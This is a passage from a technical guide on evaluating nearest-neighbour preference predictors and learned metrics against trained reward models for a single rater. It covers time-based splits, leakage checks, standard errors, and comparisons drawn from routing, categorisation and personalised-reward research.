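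The designer generally can't repair a metric by looking only at its weights and the withdrawn case. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require different results after the same deletion. If the rater had approved two tax drafts without unsupported claims, the program would have chosen the same claims metric. Withdrawing one approval should then have left the metric unchanged, because the other approval still supported it. The program needs the remaining cases to tell these situations apart. A nearest-neighbour program already has the rater's own cases, but a designer who downloads a metric fitted to other people's choices usually won't have theirs.

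Shortcuts that avoid a full refit can cause new errors. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) describes an image classifier altered to forget the digit 9. Compared with proper retraining, accuracy fell more on the digits that the network represented as most similar to 9. For a preference predictor, the equivalent would be worse predictions on the cases most like the withdrawn one.

Fitting a few weights to 300 cases takes so little computing that the program can refit them after every withdrawal, but retraining a large encoder each time is impractical. A designer who wants such an encoder should train it on other people's choices and keep this rater's judgments in the store, so that withdrawing a judgment doesn't require retraining.

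## Testing a metric against a trained predictor

A learned metric lacks some of the advantages of looking up cases, so it should predict well enough to make up for that. A designer can check this with one rater's record and, ideally, the records of a few other people. For example, a rater might have judged 300 drafts and approved 62 per cent of them.

### Splitting the record by time

The designer sorts the cases by date and uses the first 200 for fitting and the last 100 for testing. A random split would let the program predict a judgment from March using one from April, which can't happen in use, and would hide any change in the rater's taste.

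The training and test sets should not share prompts, because responses to the same prompt have much of their text in common. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) held out whole prompts for this reason in a synthetic test. Splitting by individual comparison would have put the same responses in both sets, and a trained model could have memorised which response wins.

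The designer then uses only the first 200 cases to choose the embedding, scaling, feature weights, k and the half-life of old judgments. One way is to fit each version on cases 1 to 150 and compare them on cases 151 to 200. The designer refits the chosen version on all 200 cases and tests it once on the last 100. The program can add each test case to the store after predicting it, as it would in use, provided that every method in the comparison gets the same update.

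Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, recommends measuring whether items that are close together have similar outcomes. This quick check can make a full test unnecessary. The 200 early cases form 19,900 pairs. The designer can sort these by distance and count how often the two judgments in a pair match. With an approval rate of 62 per cent, two random judgments match 53 per cent of the time. If even the closest pairs match no more often than that, voting is unlikely to work under this metric for any k. For a learned metric, the pairs must come from cases that were not used to fit it.

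### What to compare it with

The table gives invented results for this rater. The last column covers 40 extra drafts in which wording and preference conflict.

| Method | Correct, last 100 drafts | Correct, 40 conflict drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Always approve | 62 | 20 |
| Reward model fitted to everyone | 66 | 25 |
| Nearest neighbours, other raters' cases | 63 | 14 |
| Linear reward model, same embedding | 71 | 28 |
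| Nearest neighbours, this rater's cases | 70 | 13 |

The method in the first row repeats the rater's majority answer from the early cases. If the record consists of comparisons between two drafts, there is no useful majority answer, so a rule such as "pick the longer draft" can replace it. Such rules can be easy to beat. Eldagla and colleagues found that word count predicted only 50.8 per cent of 66,540 choices between AI responses.

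The general model is fitted to other people's choices and none of this rater's, so it learns the qualities that most people like, such as correctness. If a personal metric can't predict this rater's choices better than the general model does, the test gives no evidence that the metric captures anything specific to this rater.

For the third row, the designer runs the whole method, including fitting the metric, on another person's 200 cases and uses the result to predict this rater's judgments. The score should be an average over ten or more other raters, because any one of them may share this rater's taste. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) sorted raters into just two groups and kept 60 per cent of the usable information about individuals' toxicity ratings and 51 per cent for survey opinions. In data like that, a random stranger has a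 good chance of belonging to the rater's own group.

The linear reward model uses the same embedding as the metric and gives each number in it a weight, so any gap between the two methods comes from what they do with the embedding. The designer has to tune this model as carefully as the metric, especially the penalty that keeps its weights small. Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe, an earlier method for fitting reward models to individuals, which reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on its training choices and 61 per cent on new ones. Their own method, with better-chosen penalties, reached 72.5 per cent on training choices and 67 per cent on new ones. Nearest neighbours would look much better against LoRe than against the method with better-chosen penalties.

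Programs that give the retrieved cases to a language model instead of counting votes need one more control, which is to reverse every stored judgment. This always reverses a nearest-neighbour vote, but it may have little effect on a language model. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on past choices that reward models read in their prompts. On average, 86 per cent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the examples, because their accuracy on the training data was far lower without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

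### Drafts where wording and preference conflict

Testing embeddings on hard triplets showed a weakness that did not appear in ordinary comparisons, and a designer can build a similar test for one rater. Half of the 40 conflict drafts are approved drafts with a fault added and almost nothing else changed, and the other half are rejected drafts with the fault removed. The rater judges all 40, since the edits may not have the intended effect. If the rater approves half of them, a predictor that always predicts approval gets 20 right.

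In the example, nearest neighbours got 13 of the 40 right, while the linear reward model got 28 from the same embedding. The embedding therefore contains the relevant information, but the distance gives it too little weight. If both methods had failed, the embedding would be the most likely cause.

Conflict cases can be found in the existing record by picking those whose nearest neighbour has the opposite judgment, but that neighbour should be identified with a measure other than the metric under test, such as the number of shared words. If the metric under test is used to pick the cases, it will get every one wrong at k = 1 by construction.

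### Leaks

A fair test keeps its cases out of both the vote and the fitting of the metric. A metric on a 768-number embedding can fit all 300 judgments perfectly, even if they were decided by coin toss. If the fit includes the 100 test cases, nearest neighbours will get all of them right. A leave-one-out test of a fitted metric therefore has to refit the metric without each case before predicting it.

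Choosing among finished metrics by their test scores is a milder form of test-set leakage. Suppose 25 metrics each have a long-run accuracy of 70 per cent and make independent errors. On 100 test drafts, the best score among them will average about 79 per cent. Real metrics tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation will usually be smaller, but the chosen metric still needs to be tested on new drafts.

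Leaks can also come from how software stores the data. The public code for LoRe saved each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59.

A good way to catch such errors is to replace every judgment with a coin toss and rerun the whole process, from the raw record to the final score. If the test is sound, the score will be about 50 per cent. A metric fitted to the test cases could still score 100 per cent, and LoRe's formatting error would have produced a high score because the code would have marked whichever response lost the toss. This check doesn't detect near-copies of a draft on both sides of the split, so the designer has to look for those separately.

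### How much one record can show

If a method is right with probability p, its measured accuracy on n independent choices has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 70 per cent on 100 choices has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere between 61 and 79 per cent. The real uncertainty is often larger, because several drafts for the same request provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated drafts.

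Testing two methods on the same drafts allows a more precise comparison, because only the drafts on which they disagree affect the gap in accuracy. When one predicts approval and the other rejection, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on m drafts out of n, the gap has a standard error of about √m/n. Suppose nearest neighbours and "always approve" disagree on 28 of the 100 drafts, and nearest neighbours is right on 18 of those. Its lead is 8 points, with a standard error of 5.3, so this isn't clear evidence that it beats "always approve".

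Metrics with similar accuracy are even harder to separate. If two metrics disagree on a quarter of drafts and one is truly 5 percentage points more accurate, its expected lead reaches two standard errors only after 400 test drafts. Nearly 800 are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few raters will judge that many, so researchers can use one rater's record to rule out a bad metric, but rarely to choose between two decent ones.

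The conflict drafts are more informative because the gaps are larger. If the linear model and the nearest-neighbour predictor disagree on 21 of the 40, the linear model's lead of 15 drafts has a standard error of only 4.6 drafts.

A designer who serves many people can average the results over raters to estimate much more precisely which metric suits the average person. That metric may not be the best for a particular rater.

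The rater's own inconsistency also limits the score. The designer can measure it by asking the rater to judge some old drafts again. Suppose each judgment has a 90 per cent chance of matching the one the rater would usually give. Two judgments of the same draft then agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and no predictor can be right more than 90 per cent of the time in the long run.

### Neighbours against trained routers

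Some of the most thorough comparisons between nearest neighbours and trained predictors concern routers, programs that choose which language model should answer each query. A nearest-neighbour router looks up similar past queries and averages how well each model did on them.

Li scored routers on how well they balanced quality and cost. On text, nearest neighbours with k = 100 averaged 52.7, ahead of a small neural network at 51.7 and a graph network at 51.8. A linear model did slightly better, at 53.1. Random choice scored 40.4 and perfect choice 64.9. With k = 10, nearest neighbours fell to 49.2, so tuning k mattered far more than choosing between nearest neighbours and the linear model. When the queries came from a different dataset, nearest neighbours lost 2.6 points and the linear model lost 3.3, which left them almost level.

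*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks. One measure was concordance, which is the share of model pairs in which the router ranked the correct model higher, counting only pairs where one model answered the query correctly and the other didn't. With the embeddings frozen, trained routers gained at most 0.006 over nearest neighbours, whose concordance ranged from 0.665 to 0.887.

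Lu and colleagues improved eight routers slightly by retuning their encoders on about 300,000 queries. The routers' average concordance rose to 0.680, on a benchmark where no router with a frozen encoder had exceeded 0.667. But nearest neighbours with the same extra data and a larger frozen encoder matched the retuned routers' average accuracy of 69.4 per cent.

All these routers fell at least 10 points short of perfect choice. Lu and colleagues attribute this gap to the routers learning mostly which models are good overall, and little about which model suits a particular query. Nearest neighbours can also learn which models are good overall. A preference predictor could reach a similar plateau by learning what people like in general. If so, we could not tell from a tie between nearest neighbours and a reward model how well either predicts personal taste.

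These studies predict whether a language model will perform well, not what a person will choose. The routers also had far more data than one rater can supply. Even the smaller version of Lu and colleagues' own benchmark has about 23,000 training queries. The studies make nearest neighbours a serious baseline, but they can't show that neighbours will match a reward model on a few hundred personal judgments.

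### Stored examples against averages

Psychologists have compared similar methods as theories of how people sort things into categories. An exemplar model compares a new item with every stored member of each category, much like the soft nearest-neighbour rule. A prototype model compares the item only with the average member of each category.

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, tested prototype and exemplar models on more than 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 small photographs, such as whether a blurry picture showed a cat or a dog. They described the photographs in five ways, from raw pixels to the internal numbers of image classifiers. The choice of description affected accuracy much more than the choice of model. Both models predicted people's answers well with numbers from two classifiers trained on labelled photographs, and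 poorly with the other three descriptions.

The preprint *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) concluded that prototype models outperform exemplar models when the description is good. The published version concludes only that they perform comparably. Even that was surprising, because exemplar models had usually performed better in laboratory studies with simple shapes. Simulations suggested a reason: a complicated boundary between categories needs many stored examples when there are few dimensions, but a simple boundary often does as well when there are many. The way the two classifiers were trained also favoured simple boundaries, which may have helped the prototype models.

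The best prototype models weighted each dimension, with the weights fitted to people's answers. The basic version, which had no fitted weights, did worse than the image classifiers' own outputs. This supports learning a metric, although the researchers had about 50 judgments per photograph to learn from.

In *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) trained the description together with the categories. They also tried a compromise between prototypes and exemplars, with several typical points per category. With one network design, the error in predicting people's uncertainty was 0.55 for prototypes, 0.57 for exemplars and 0.45 for the compromise. With another design, all three errors were between 0.72 and 0.74.

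A prototype is therefore worth adding to the comparisons for a single rater. Let a be the average embedding of the approved drafts and r that of the rejected ones. A new draft x is closer to a than to r when

2x·(a − r) + ‖r‖² − ‖a‖² > 0

This is a linear reward model whose weights come from two averages, so it needs almost no fitting. If it predicts as well as nearest neighbours, the individual precedents add little accuracy, though the rater may still want to see them. The results on photographs don't show whether it will predict as well, because naming an object is a different task from liking a draft, and the models predicted the pooled answers of many people.

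### Reward models for one person

A linear reward model on a general-purpose embedding may be too weak a baseline. The model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* would be a stronger one. It computes a person's score for a response as w·φ, where φ holds the features shared by everyone and w holds that person's weights. Adapting it to a new person therefore requires fitting only w, by logistic regression.

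The researchers tested this on 500 simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length. With ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70 per cent of that user's choices, and with 30 it adapted well. They also fitted personal weights to features from a reward model whose training had not distinguished between people, but this did no better than making no adjustment. A nearest-neighbour method that only matches a linear model on such features may therefore be much less accurate than a trained model could be.

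Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. In their other-user control, they predicted a user's held-out choices twice, once with the weights fitted to that user and once with those of another user chosen at random. For simulated users with strong individual tastes, the user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate. On PRISM and Community Alignment, two large collections of real people's choices between AI responses, the advantage was about zero.

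On Community Alignment, even users with at least 250 comparisons gained nothing from their personal weights. New users did no better with weights fitted to between 5 and 50 of their own comparisons than with the shared weights, and did slightly worse with 5. When the researchers planted a strong personal signal in the PRISM data, the method detected it, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that their one embedding model doesn't represent well.

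The other-user control can also fail because of the candidate texts rather than the predictor. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several personalised methods for choosing among 64 candidate texts. Giving the trained methods another user's fitted parameters or past examples changed the results by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a language model had written all 64 candidates with the user's profile in its prompt, so they were already tailored to that user. A designer should run the control on drafts that differ in ways people disagree about.

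Personal records help on some tasks. Sorensen and colleagues trained a language model to predict ratings of opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral questions. A rater's past ratings improved its predictions on all four large datasets, and helped more than a written summary of the rater's values. On two smaller datasets, including one drawn from PRISM, the results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

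Wang and colleagues' remedy for models that ignore labels is a trained reward model that works much like case lookup. For each past choice, it adjusts a layer of the network using k⁺ and k⁻, the layer's internal numbers for the chosen and rejected responses. For a new response with numbers k, the layer's output then moves in a direction associated with high reward by an amount proportional to

Σ (k⁺·k − k⁻·k)

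Each past choice counts in favour of the new response to the extent that the response resembles the chosen option more than the rejected one. This is a similarity-weighted vote in which a network trained on many users computes the similarities. This method beat the best competing methods by up to 5.85 percentage points.

A non-exhaustive search of papers published since 2025 found no study that directly compares nearest-neighbour voting with a trained reward model on one real rater's choices. ModernNCA is competitive with the best trained models on general tabular data, and *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* compared nearest-neighbour methods with linear ones, but its users were invented. For now, a designer has to run the comparison on the rater's own recorded choices.

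### What to change when a test fails

| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours share only wording | The embedding mostly reflects topic and style | Describing cases: extract the aspect that matters before embedding, or add a feature for it |
| One hub dominates the lists | One case lies close to everything | Measuring distance: ask the rater about that case, then correct for hubs |
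| Accuracy collapses on conflict drafts, but a linear model copes | The distance gives the relevant differences too little weight | Learning the metric: fit weights or a projection |
| Both methods collapse on conflict drafts | The embedding may not represent the difference | Describing cases: try another embedding or hand-chosen features |
| Other raters' cases do as well | People agree about these drafts, or the drafts are already tailored to the rater | Choosing cases: test drafts that divide people, and use a shared model if the result is the same |
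| "Always approve" does as well | The store has too few rejections, or k is too large | Setting k: try a smaller one, and collect more judgments of the rarer kind |
| Accuracy is high on early cases and low on later ones | The metric overfits, or the rater's taste has changed | Learning the metric: fit fewer weights, or give old cases less influence |
| Coin-toss judgments score well above 50 per cent | Test answers have leaked into the fit | Splitting the record: rebuild the split and check the formatting |
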